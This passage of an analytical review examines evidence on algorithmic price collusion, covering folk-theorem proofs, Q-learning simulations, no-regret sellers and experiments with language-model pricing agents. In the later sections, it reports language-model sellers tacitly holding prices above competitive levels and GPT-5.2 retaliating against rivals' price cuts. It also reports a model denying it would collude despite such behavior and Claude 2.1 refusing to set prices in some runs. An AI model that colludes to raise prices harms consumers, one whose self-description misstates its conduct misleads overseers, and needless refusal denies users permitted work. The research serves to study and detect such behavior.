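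### What theory predicts

Simulations show only what happened in the simulated markets, so several theorists have tried to get more general results by extending the folk theorem to programs that learn. The folk theorem, an old result about repeated games, holds that if players are patient enough, any feasible division of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to.

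In *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the folk theorem for learners of limited ability. Their players record how the others have behaved, remember a fixed number of past periods, and choose a nearly best response with occasional mistakes. If they remember enough, are patient enough and make few enough mistakes, then for any division of payoffs the folk theorem covers, they have a nonzero chance of learning strategies that come close to it. Those strategies are also close to best responses in every situation, including after a price cut, which is more than Calvano and colleagues' programs achieved. The result requires that players see one another's past actions, and it covers only potential games, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing its own action.

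Cartea and colleagues conclude that competition authorities are right to be concerned. The theorem only partly supports this. It shows that limited learners can reach a collusive arrangement, but not how often they will, because the probability only has to be above zero and could be one in a million. The theorem also applies equally to payoffs barely above the competitive level and to monopoly profits.

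*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) proves that Q-learners with limited memory are drawn to any equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by switching strategies, provided they start near it. Many of these equilibria are collusive. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) points out that the result depends on where the learners start and requires a sufficiently small learning rate. The result therefore helps explain why two programs stay at a high price, but it explains much less about how they reach that price without prior learning.

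Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study which equilibrium learners end up in. Each player forms a belief about how the others behave, plays a nearly best response, and tests the belief against what it observes. A player discards a belief that fails the test. It may also discard one that passes in order to explore, but it does this less often the better it is doing. The player doing worst is therefore the most likely to disrupt an arrangement, and in the long run the players spend almost all their time in arrangements where the worst-off player does as well as possible. In a market where sellers choose quantities, all sellers then earn profits above the competitive level, given enough patience, memory and information. Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable under these conditions.

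That is the strongest theoretical claim for premise 2, but the learners in it aren't Q-learning programs. A Q-learning seller explores on a fixed schedule however much it earns, so it lacks the mechanism that drives Wang and Wu's result. Their learners also work out a response to an explicit belief about the rival, and a Q-table contains no such belief. In Wang and Wu's model, a longer memory never lowers the worst-off player's selected payoff, but in Calzolari and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the programs remembered three periods instead of one, probably because the larger table was harder to fill.

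### How much a forced cut can prove

The forced cut tests whether a seller loses money by cutting its price while its rival goes on using the rule it has learned. In the standard duopoly, it nearly always does. Together with the best-response calculation, this rules out the simplest version of the artefact reading, in which the sellers overcharge because each is overlooking an easy profit. Authorities could never test human managers this way, but Calvano and colleagues suggest that an agency could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of the market.

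The answer holds for two programs that have finished learning and whose rules are frozen, but it may not hold for a rival that is still learning. It also doesn't address the objections that learning takes far too long and that the two sellers are suspiciously well matched. When Calvano and colleagues gave a trained program a new partner, most of the coordination disappeared until the two had adapted.

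It also leaves open how the programs came to punish. Calvano and colleagues take it as a sign of genuine collusion that harsher punishment went with higher profit across learning settings (a correlation of 0.76). But they measured harshness as a percentage cut, and with the main settings the punishing seller cut its price to about the same level wherever it started, to about 1.53 from a usual price of 1.70 and about 1.57 from 1.93. A higher starting price therefore makes the percentage bigger, so at least some of the correlation comes from how they measured harshness.

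The price level of the apparent retaliation suggests that some of it may be left over from early in learning. Against a rival that picks its prices at random, the most profitable price on the list is 1.58, and the programs' starting tables favour 1.58 in every state. The starting numbers carry almost no weight by the end of learning, but the programs made many of their visits to uncommon states early on, while the rival was still choosing largely at random and a price near 1.58 was the right response. If so, the punishment would still make price cuts unprofitable and deter them, but deterrence would not be the reason it developed.

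## Evidence that high prices come from flawed learning

A seller can also keep its price high because it has never learned that a lower one would earn more. Economists and computer scientists have identified several ways this happens. None requires punishment, and most work even if the sellers can't remember what their rival charged.

### A market with two prices

Suppose two sellers can each charge a high price or a low price. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Whatever its rival does, a seller earns 1 more by charging the low price, so in a single round both sellers should charge the low price.

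Suppose the sellers now learn by trial and error, each charging each price half the time and tracking its average earnings at that price. If their trials are independent, the high price earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. The low price averages 2.5, so both sellers correctly learn to charge it.

But suppose both sellers happen to try the high price in the same periods and the low price in the same periods. The high price then earns an average of 3 and the low price an average of 1, so both settle on the high price without ever having observed the 4 that either could earn by undercutting the other.

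The trials don't have to match perfectly. If the two sellers charge the same price in a share m of the periods, their averages are

high price: 3 × m

low price: 1 × m + 4 × (1 − m) = 4 − 3m

and the high price looks better whenever m is above two thirds. The averages are accurate records of what happened. The mistake lies in using them to predict what a seller would earn if it changed its price alone.

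### How the trials come to move together

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found that one cause of high prices is the software itself. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that two copies of a program that makes no random choices will always try the same prices at the same time, so neither can observe the benefit of undercutting the other. Suppose that both copies try the high price once, try the low price once, and then stay with whichever has the better average. Each earns 3 at the high price and 1 at the low price, so both charge the high price from then on.

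In a real market, chance differences in sales would give the two programs different records, and eventually one would try the low price alone. It would earn 4, but its average for the low price would rise only to 2.5, which might not be enough to change its behaviour. It would need three such trials before the low price looked better than the high one.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) showed that programs can synchronize even when they experiment at random. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, this can happen when a program updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. In the two-price market, for example, suppose each program moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the profit it has just earned, and both start with estimates that are correct against a rival pricing at random, 2.5 for the low price and 1.5 for the high price.

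Both programs start with the low price and earn 1 a period, so their estimates for it fall. After 11 periods, each program's estimate has fallen to 1.47, and both switch to the high price together. Each now earns 3 a period, and its estimate for the high price rises. Its estimate for the low price stays at 1.47, although cutting its price would now earn it 4.

The programs can settle on the high price even if their starting estimates differ. If one starts with an estimate of 2.3 for the low price instead of 2.5, it tries the high price alone in periods 11 and 15, earns nothing and returns to the low price each time. In period 21 both programs try the high price together, and both stay there. Random trials of the low price can still draw a program back to it, but if the rival keeps its price high, it takes nine trials to raise the program's estimate for the low price from 1.47 to above 3.

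Updating both estimates after every period removes the problem. While both sellers charge the low price, each program calculates that the high price would have earned nothing and lowers its estimate for that price too. With the starting values above, the estimate for the low price stays exactly 1 higher, and neither program ever switches. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021, 2022) report this kind of result from their pricing simulations. *Artificial Collusion* summarises their work as showing that programs reach competitive prices when they take account of what other prices would have earned, and that the high prices depend on slower learning. Den Boer and colleagues say this shows how sensitive high prices are to "just a little more intelligence". "Information" may be the better word, because a seller has to know its demand curve to calculate what an untried price would have earned.

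These mechanisms explain the behavior of Q-learning sellers in the standard duopoly less well than one might expect. The sellers updated only one cell at a time, which should have made them vulnerable to these mechanisms, but they ended close to the competitive price when Calvano and colleagues removed their memory of past prices. The likely reason is that their vast number of independent random trials kept their estimates accurate.

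### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, traced some high prices to too little exploration. Their programs didn't store enough about the past to carry out a threat of punishment. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report that the programs didn't settle on high prices at full capacity, but could when their ability to explore was limited. Abada and Lambin also doubt that forcing a one-period price cut can show that sellers punish each other.

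However, more exploration doesn't always lower prices. Den Boer and colleagues simulated a version of the standard duopoly in which Q-learning sellers base their choices on last period's prices and can set only the competitive price (1.47) or the monopoly price (1.93). They varied β, the speed at which exploration fades, and counted how often both sellers ended with strategies that punish undercutting and are best responses to each other.

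| Speed at which exploration fades (β) | Runs ending in a punishing equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 55% |

Here longer exploration produced more collusion, because the sellers had time to find strategies that worked. Abada and Lambin's explanation therefore fits much better when sellers can't punish each other than when they can. Anyone who blames a high price on too little exploration needs to show that more exploration would have lowered the price in that market.

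### What a program learns from

Many learning programs store past experiences and learn from a random sample of them, a method called experience replay. Han (2025), in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, studies how the choice of sample affects prices. An early version, from March 2021, gives price levels from experiments with the standard duopoly. In most of these experiments, Han replaced the table with a small neural network that estimates the value of every price at once.

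| Learning method | What it learns from | Prices it settles on |
|---|---|---|
| Table | One random past period at a time | Lower than with ordinary Q-learning, but many still well above 1.47 |
| Network | A random sample of past periods | Mostly 1.47 and 1.51 |
| Network | The latest 128 periods | Slightly above 1.51 |
| Network | Only periods in which it earned no more than its rival | 1.79 |

With random samples, the two networks averaged about 1.50 at the end of a typical session, close to the competitive price of 1.473. They charged the same price whatever had happened in the previous period, so they could not punish each other. The experiment changed both the sampling and the network, and the table-based version suggests that sampling alone accounts for only part of the drop in price.

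The price in the last row is almost the same as in Calvano and colleagues' best-known result, 1.78, but a completely different mechanism produces it. In the two-price market, a seller that discards every period in which it beat its rival has no record of earning 4 by undercutting. Its remaining records show the low price earning 1 and the high price earning either 3 or 0. The high price therefore looks better as long as the rival charges it more than a third of the time.

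When Han forced one of these sellers to cut its price, both returned to 1.79 in the next period, with no retaliation. By the demand formula, either seller could have earned roughly a tenth more by charging about 1.61, for as long as its rival's policy stayed fixed. The high price is therefore a learning artefact, since neither seller had learned the more profitable price.

A firm has no obvious reason to delete its best periods from its software's memory. In the 2025 version, Han uses a gentler rule that makes a program more or less likely to learn from actions after which rivals have outperformed it. Making the program more likely to learn from those actions still tends to raise prices, while making it less likely leads to the competitive price. Han notes that about 43 percent of S&P 500 firms tie some pay to performance relative to competitors, and takes this as a reason to expect that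 some firms dislike falling behind. If their software reflected that dislike by learning less from those actions, it would charge the competitive price.

### Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's case against Q-learning

The most thorough critique of the Q-learning evidence is *Artificial Collusion*. *Management Science* published it online in June 2026, according to Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). The figures here come from the December 2022 working paper; the published abstract is milder. In 2022, den Boer and colleagues still wrote that Q-learning "has not been shown to collude".

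**Some sellers only seem to punish price cuts.** With two prices and one period of memory, a seller has 16 possible strategies, few enough to check every pair. Den Boer and colleagues found three equilibria. In one, both sellers always charge the low price. In another, they charge the high price until one of them cuts it, then charge the low price forever. In the third, which game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift, both sellers charge the low price for one period after a cut, then return to the high price.

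The two punishing strategies aren't equilibria at the start of learning, because a rival that chooses mostly at random can't be deterred. With a discount factor of 0.95, permanent punishment becomes an equilibrium once fewer than 52 percent of choices are random, and one-period punishment once fewer than 29 percent are. In the main simulation, this happened after 6,633 and 12,308 periods, and the sellers began to adopt each strategy only after it had become an equilibrium.

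Of 1,000 runs, 43 percent ended in a punishing equilibrium and about 4 percent in the low-price one. The other 53 percent ended with pairs of strategies that weren't in equilibrium. Yet both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, so much of the overcharging came from pairs in which at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy.

Den Boer and colleagues also built an example to show that such sellers can pass the forced price-cut test. In it, sellers A and B both charge the low price only after A has undercut B. If a researcher forces A to cut, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. The cut loses A money overall if its discount factor is above 0.27. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, but A never reacts when B cuts, so B could undercut A in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338.

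The example is a good reason to force each seller to cut its price in turn, but it doesn't overturn Calvano and colleagues' evidence. They also computed best responses and found that in about half of their sessions neither seller could improve on its behaviour at the prices reached. The deterrent must be real in those sessions, because if a one-period cut would raise profit, a high price can be each seller's best choice only when the cut brings a loss later. Den Boer and colleagues' own figure of 43 percent is close to Calvano and colleagues' half.

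**Learning time.** Calvano and colleagues' programs needed at least 400,000 periods to settle. Profit gain measures what the sellers earn after that, which hardly counts toward the sellers' own objective. At a discount factor of 0.95, a euro earned 165 periods from now is worth a fiftieth of a cent today. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that everything a seller earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1 percent to the present value of all its profits, whatever prices the two sellers charge.

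In the first 165 periods, the programs choose at random more than 164 times on average. They still earn good profits, because nearly every price on the standard list is above the competitive price. Two sellers that pick prices from this list at random charge 1.70 on average and have a profit gain of about 0.50 without learning anything. When den Boer and colleagues centred the list on the competitive price instead, sellers pricing at random earned 22 percent less than they would under ordinary competition.

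The figure of 165 depends on the discount factor, and 0.95 is very low for a firm that changes its prices often. For daily pricing at an interest rate of 3.7 percent a year, the discount factor is 0.9999, and the relevant horizon grows to about 84,500 periods. At 0.99998, the horizon exceeds 400,000 periods. But Q-learning performs poorly when the discount factor is this high. In the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in punishing equilibria fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1.

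The time needed for learning is also a problem. At one price change a minute, 850,000 periods would last about 19 months, and the firm would have to charge many random prices during that time. Calvano and colleagues suggested training the programs beforehand in a simulated market, so that they could "start to collude the moment they engage in real action". Den Boer and colleagues reply that a pricing program can't practise alone, as a board-game program can, because it isn't given the rules and must learn from actual customers how demand responds to price. That seems right for a new product, but it is less convincing for a firm with years of sales data, which could estimate demand and train its software on the estimate.

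The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations ran matched programs that started at the same moment. They also had help that real firms would lack. Although they supposedly knew nothing about the market, their starting tables came from the demand formula, and their price list was built around the competitive and monopoly prices. Den Boer and colleagues expect the results to hold if each firm chose its own learning rate and exploration speed within reason, but are less confident that they would hold if the firms started on different dates.

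Why would a firm choose Q-learning in the first place? Den Boer and colleagues compared it with Exp3, a well-known method that charges a price more often the better it has paid, and doesn't look at what the rival charged. They scored each program on its discounted profit over the whole relevant horizon, with 0 for competition and 1 for monopoly. At a discount factor of 0.9999 the results were:

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
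|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, but both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. The choice of algorithm therefore has the same structure as the two-price market, and firms using Q-learning would need some reason not to switch to Exp3. At a discount factor of 0.95, the choice made almost no difference.

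The comparison is weaker evidence against trained Q-learning programs than it appears, because after 84,500 periods a Q-learning seller with these settings still picks more than 70 percent of its prices at random. Exp3 beat a program that had hardly begun to use what it had learned, and the result doesn't show how Exp3 would do against one that had learned to punish.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, also treat the matching as a sign of collusion, arguing that the settings needed for algorithms to collude typically require their designers to collude explicitly with one another. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *Naive Algorithmic Collusion*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They find that a supplier distributing one program to several firms doesn't have to build in any tendency towards high prices, because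 some common learning methods produce them anyway. The outcome depends heavily on the method, and under some conditions nobody can know in advance whether the programs will appear to collude. If they are right, an authority that searched for an agreement between firms using the same popular product might find none.

Den Boer and colleagues do think that better programs could collude, and they cite two papers, both co-written by den Boer, that construct programs that learn to collude. They suggest that such a program needs a part that looks for a joint high price, a part that competes, and a part that decides which to use against the present rival. To count as a practical threat, it should work with random and unknown demand, without having to start at the same time as its rivals, and should earn good discounted profits even against competitive rivals, a standard that simple Q-learning does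 not meet.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues agree that some high prices are mistakes. Their 2020 paper distinguishes collusion sustained by punishment from "a failure to optimize". Their later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion, Genuine and Spurious* (2023), uses "genuine" for tacit collusion and "spurious" for a learning artefact.

The two sides disagree about whether high prices in the Q-learning simulations come from threats of punishment or from flawed learning, and the evidence suggests a mixture. Flawed learning alone does not easily explain how the sellers respond to forced price cuts, or why sellers without a memory set near-competitive prices. But den Boer and colleagues' non-equilibrium runs would be hard to explain if every high price rested on an effective threat. Their argument about learning time does not settle the question, because sellers may still learn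 a real strategy even if it takes them 97 years. It does make Q-learning an unlikely cause of high prices in actual shops.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices can be high even when no threat supports them and no seller is making a mistake, which both sides assume is impossible. In their simplest market, two sellers with no costs offer identical goods, and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Prices run in small steps up to a maximum of 1. The monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to zero.

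The first seller installs a no-regret program. Regret is the gap between what the program earned and what the best single price would have earned against the same sequence of rival prices:

regret = (profit from the best fixed price, chosen with hindsight) − (profit actually earned)

A no-regret program keeps this gap small relative to the number of periods, whatever its rival does. Many standard learning methods have this property. The second seller looks for a profitable way to price against that program. It can draw its prices from a fixed probability distribution and never react to the first seller, so it cannot threaten the first seller.

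A short calculation shows how this can keep prices high. Suppose the second seller picks its price at random, with a 0.37/p chance of charging p or more for any p between 0.37 and 1. It then charges the maximum of 1 with probability 0.37. If the first seller charges any price p in that range, its chance of making a sale is about 0.37/p, so it earns about 0.37 on average regardless of p. A tiny change to the second seller's odds makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice.

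Once the first seller's program has learned this, it charges just below 1 and sells only when its rival charges 1. The second seller makes the remaining sales at lower prices and also earns 0.37 on average. (The exact number is 1/e, which gives the second seller its highest profit from odds of this form.) Buyers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' theorems guarantee only a small constant fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical evidence suggests the fraction is at least 0.74.

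Prices end up high even if the second seller optimises poorly, as long as its policy earns it at least as much as random pricing would. The first seller shares in the profits. The first program may also meet a stricter condition called no swap regret, which means it couldn't have earned much more by replacing every use of one price with another. In that case, there are fixed probabilities with which the second seller can choose its prices so that the two programs form an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing its software.

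Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the result to a form of logit demand, provided buyers are sensitive enough to price. But total demand is fixed throughout, so buyers can't respond to high prices by buying nothing, as they can in the standard duopoly. The result also depends on one seller committing to its program before the other optimises against it. When both sellers use common no-regret methods that respond to average past profits, prices in the winner-takes-all market end up competitive.

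Other researchers have proposed treating low swap regret as a sign that a program competes, because prices become competitive if every seller's program has it. A regulator that approved the first seller's program on this basis would have approved one of the two programs that together keep prices high.

The arrangement may contain a deterrent. With its rival charging just below 1, the second seller could charge slightly less in every period and take the whole market at nearly 1, almost three times its usual profit. But it couldn't gain from this for long, because the first program would learn to undercut it. Nobody designed that response as a threat, and it would follow any lasting change in the second seller's prices. Still, it limits the gain from undercutting, as punishment does in tacit collusion. The usual test, a forced price cut lasting one period, would probably fail to detect this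 response because the cut would barely move the first program's averages.

Premise 2 therefore needs more categories than "strategy" and "accident". To predict whether a high price will last, it is more useful to ask whether one seller could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Han's sellers at 1.79 could, so one better-informed seller could upset their arrangement. The Q-learning pairs that reached equilibrium couldn't gain much against the strategies their rivals had learned. Neither could the no-regret program and its partner, even though no one had programmed either of them to make a threat.

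## Language-model sellers that cannot talk to each other

Den Boer and colleagues' objection that Q-learning programs take far too long to learn largely does not apply to language models. Fish and colleagues ran their language-model sellers for 300 periods. At one price change an hour, that is twelve and a half days, compared with 97 years for Calvano and colleagues' programs.

In slides for an April 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues add that language models also avoid a second weakness of Q-learning, that a cleverer rival can exploit it. The evidence on this is mixed. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested sellers in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One design of language-model seller took 71 to 72 percent of the profit over 2,000 periods against Exp3, the method that beat Q-learning in den Boer and colleagues'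 comparison, and did equally well against three other standard learners. But a seller built like Fish and colleagues' did badly against a program called coin betting, which uses the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. Coin betting stayed just below the language model's price and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. A firm may therefore have good reason to buy a language-model seller, but so may its competitor to buy a program that undercuts it.

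### What each seller sees

Fish and colleagues' latest revision dates from March 2026, although its title page still says March 2025. It uses the standard duopoly. In every period, each seller's program sends one query to the model, which contains:

- the goal, in ordinary words, of maximising profit in the long run
- the cost of a unit, and a statement that no customer would pay more than a certain amount (2.34 times the monopoly price)
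- both sellers' prices, and the seller's own sales and profit, for the last 100 periods
- two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the model wrote in the previous period

The model replies with its observations, new text for both files, and a price. The query doesn't include the demand formula or any indication that the rival is a program, let alone the same model.

The notes matter because the model keeps nothing from one query to the next. With its notes, a seller alone in the market found the monopoly price in all 12 runs. When Fish and colleagues erased both files of notes after every period, it succeeded in only 6.

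They also ran the market at three price scales, with a cost of $1, $3.20 or $10, because a model might treat $2 and $20 differently. They then rescaled the results.

The main runs used GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, so the results are for a model that is long out of date. Fish and colleagues chose it because it was the only one of five models that could price properly without a competitor. Two of the three runs with Claude 2.1 stopped early because the model refused to set prices. After its first 100 periods alone in the market, GPT-4 earned 99 percent of the best possible profit in 96 percent of periods. This result makes one version of the artefact reading less likely, since GPT-4 could clearly find a profitable price when it had no rival.

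### Two sets of instructions

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both make long-run profit the top priority and tell the model to explore many pricing strategies. They differ only in what follows:

- The **profit wording** repeats that profit is the goal and that the model should "not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The **undercutting wording** allows "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data, mentions that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and tells the model to settle on a strategy only when it is confident that nothing earns more.

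Neither wording mentions retaliation, price wars or cooperation with the other seller.

Over the last 50 periods, both wordings produced prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Sellers with the undercutting wording charged 1.69 on average and earned 0.286 each, a profit gain of about 0.55. Sellers with the profit wording charged considerably more, and their profits came close to the monopoly maximum. In some of those runs, prices rose above the monopoly price of 1.92, so both sellers would have earned more if both had charged less.

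Prices could settle quickly. In one example from Fish and colleagues, where a seller had slightly different instructions, that seller opened at 1.50 and its rival at 3.75. By the eighth period both were charging 1.85, and in the ninth they charged 1.80.

A firm that chose the profit wording over the undercutting wording would have no reason to think it was choosing a higher price for its customers. This makes the instructions hard to regulate. An authority could ban instructions to collude, but the instruction that raised prices here was only to look after profits.

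### A newer model and other variations

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-wording runs with GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning. OpenAI had released that model in December 2025 and has released newer ones since. Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The average profit per seller was 0.272, a profit gain of 0.43, and the median was 0.292, a gain of 0.60.

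These averages hide a lot of variation. By the demand formula, two sellers that both charged 1.79 would earn 0.325 each, much more than the sellers actually averaged. So in some runs the sellers must have charged very different prices, or prices so high that they reduced their own profits. GPT-5.2 still overcharged, but GPT-4 had come closer to the monopoly profit with the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues also found high prices when they matched identical, patient sellers running GPT-5-mini.

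Fish and colleagues' other variations all used GPT-4:

| Change | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random swings in demand | 42 | High prices with both wordings, higher with the profit wording |
| One seller has a better product | 24 | Both overcharge; the better product costs more and earns more |
| One seller has each wording | 21 | Both overcharge; the seller with the undercutting wording charges less and earns more |
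| Undercutting wording, plus a preference for earlier profit | 12 | Average price 1.685, against 1.689 without the change |

The swings in demand were mild, changing a seller's sales by about 1 percent at the competitive price and 5 or 6 percent at the monopoly price. Both sellers could still see each other's prices, including any cuts. This is a much easier test than the one Calzolari and colleagues set their Q-learning sellers.

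When the two sellers had different wordings, the one with the profit wording charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but still did worse than its rival.

Telling the sellers that earlier profit is always better than later profit did not change the price. This is only weak evidence against the theory that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Impatient sellers are harder to deter, but the instruction didn't specify how impatient the sellers should be. It is true of sellers with discount factors both above and below the 0.39 needed to sustain the monopoly price. The instruction also made the sellers' plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, possibly because the wording drew attention to the future.

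Fish and colleagues also tested auctions, where profits again depended largely on the emphasis of the instructions. In each of 300 rounds, two bidders with the same value for an item submitted sealed bids, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. There were 12 runs for each wording of the instructions. With instructions that included a reminder that higher bids win more often, the bidders earned an average of 0.006 of the item's value. With a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, they earned an average of 0.115 of the value, which is what two bidders would earn if both bid about 77 percent of it.

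Sellers can also coordinate silently by dividing up a market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two language-model firms that could not communicate each withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply. Their cost differences partly explain this specialisation, so it is less clearly collusive than identical sellers charging high prices.

### Putting a thought into the notes

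GPT-4 wrote 88,419 sentences of plans in the main experiment. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one, according to Fish and colleagues' measure of similarity in meaning. About 60 percent of the 221 came from sellers given the profit wording.

To test whether these notes influence the price, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation. They took a finished run, reset it to the start of an early period, and replaced one seller's notes with a single sentence about price wars. Then they let the model set its price again and compared the new price with the original. They used three such sentences. A typical one advised against large price drops because they risk a price war that would erode profits. With 42 runs, two sellers, 12 periods and three sentences, they had 3,024 new prices to compare.

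The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup according to Fish and colleagues. That is less than a tenth of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The rise was 0.058 for sellers with the undercutting wording and 0.020 for sellers with the profit wording, perhaps because sellers with the profit wording were already pricing in line with that thought.

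One weakness of this comparison is that deleting a seller's old notes could itself change its price. Another test largely deals with this. Fish and colleagues deleted the old notes in the same way, but inserted sentences in favour of undercutting. This time the average price fell by 0.038 across the 4,032 prices they collected, so the content of the notes does affect the price.

It is less certain that fear of a price war is the part of the content that matters. Each of the three sentences gives an instruction (don't drop the price sharply, or don't keep undercutting) and a reason for it. A model that just followed the instruction would raise its price whether or not it expected retaliation. Fish and colleagues don't report testing a sentence that gave the instruction without mentioning a price war, which would have separated the two effects. They also inserted the sentences only in periods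 2 to 13, when prices were still settling, so the results are better evidence of how sellers arrive at a high price than of why they still charge it 250 periods later.

A model's descriptions of itself are a poorer guide to its behavior than its notes. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in October 2024 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion if it helped to set prices, the answer was no.

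### Would the retaliation deter anyone?

To find out how the sellers actually responded to each other, Fish and colleagues fitted a simple equation to prices from periods 101 to 300. For sellers with the profit wording it is

p₁(now) = constant + 0.484 × p₁(last period) + 0.103 × p₂(last period)

If the rival charged 10 cents less last period, the seller charges about 1 cent less now, and roughly half of any change in its own price carries over into the next period. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that fade over several periods. Both effects are smaller for sellers with the undercutting wording, which charge about 0.22 cents less if the rival charged 10 cents less, and carry over about 28% of any change in their own price.

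They don't calculate whether a response of this size would make a price cut unprofitable. It is easy to check with the demand formula. Suppose one seller cuts its price for a single period and then returns to its old price. The other seller's price falls by 0.103 of the cut, then by 0.484 of that amount, and so on. Added up over all later periods, the response is

0.103 × (1 + 0.484 + 0.484² + …) = 0.103 / (1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.20

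of the original cut. The most tempting cut from the monopoly price, from 1.92 to 1.66, would thus bring a total response of about 0.05. Near the monopoly price, every cent that the rival takes off its price for one period costs a seller about half a cent of profit (with total demand set at 1), so the retaliation would cost about 0.026. The cut itself gains about 0.074.

| | Profit wording | Undercutting wording |
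|---|---|---|
| Response to the rival's last price | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| Carry-over from the seller's own last price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Total response, as a share of the cut | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Cost of the retaliation after a cut from 1.92 to 1.66 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Gain from the cut | 0.074 | 0.074 |

Only the first two rows are Fish and colleagues' estimates. On these figures, a seller given either wording would gain by cutting its price. The result is similar at 1.69, the average price with the undercutting wording. The best cut from that price gains the seller about 0.016, and the retaliation costs it about 0.002.

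Deterring the cut from 1.92 would take a total response of a little over half the cut, nearly three times the estimate for the profit wording. Statistical error is unlikely to explain the gap, because both coefficients would have to be at the very top of their 95 percent ranges.

GPT-4's sellers respond to a rival's price cut even less than a seller with no interest in punishing the rival would. A seller that cares only about this period's profit should cut its price too, because the rival's cut lowers its own most profitable price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a seller would lower its price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. GPT-4's sellers lowered theirs by 10% of the cut in the next period, which looks more like inattention than retaliation.

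The average could mislead because the equation assumes that a seller responds to a large price cut in the same proportion as to a small one. The equation describes ordinary price movements late in a run, many of them probably small. A seller might ignore a change of 2 cents but start a price war over a change of 26 cents. Fish and colleagues never forced a seller to cut its price, so their data can't rule this out.

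### Forced price cuts

Tran and Yu did force price cuts. They copied a running market and its sellers, made one seller in the copy cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's next price with its price in the original. Both versions used the same random seeds, so in principle only the cut could make them differ.

They first checked the method on Q-learning sellers in the standard duopoly, which lowered their prices by 1.3 times the cut. (These sellers also lowered their prices after a forced price rise. Their response is therefore to any departure from the usual prices, and not specifically to undercutting.)

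Tran and Yu next ran language models with Fish and colleagues' instructions and note files. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b priced close to the competitive level. When its rival cut its price by 10 percent, the model lowered its own by 0.23 of that amount, no more than a seller that ignores the future would. Tran and Yu then told the same model that only the current period's profit counted, which left it no reason to punish a price cut, and fitted an equation like Fish and colleagues' to its prices. The coefficient on the rival's last price was still positive, at 0.21, twice what Fish and colleagues had found for GPT-4, so a positive coefficient is not evidence of punishment.

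GPT-5.2, by contrast, matched a 10 percent price cut in full when given the profit wording and a high level of reasoning. It lowered its price by 1.01 times the cut, whereas a seller maximising current profit would lower its price by 0.37 times the cut. It didn't match the cut in full when told that only the current period counted. Under the demand formula, a seller that cuts its price 10 percent from the monopoly level gains about 0.068, but loses about 0.095 after discounting if its rival fully matches the cut for one period. A response of this size would therefore be enough to deter the cut. Tran and Yu also measured what the cuts earned, but the results were too noisy to confirm that the cuts lost money.

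At least one model, then, responds strongly to large price cuts, and the average retaliation in the GPT-4 data may understate how those sellers would have responded to one. Although the GPT-5.2 sellers could punish price cuts, only two of their eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. In the other six, one pair settled above the monopoly price, one pair charged unequal prices, two pairs settled on low prices, and two were still lowering their prices when the session ended after 100 periods. Average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, which could be chance with so few sessions. This mixture of outcomes would also explain why Fish and colleagues' GPT-5.2 sellers earned so much less than their average price would suggest.

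GPT-5.2 also wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. GPT-4 had done so in fewer than 1 percent of its plans, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Tran and Yu searched for more words and included the model's reasoning. The smaller models they tested wrote about price wars in up to 16 percent of responses, but none of them retaliated. For most models, writing about price wars is weak evidence that the model would retaliate.

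### What else could hold prices up

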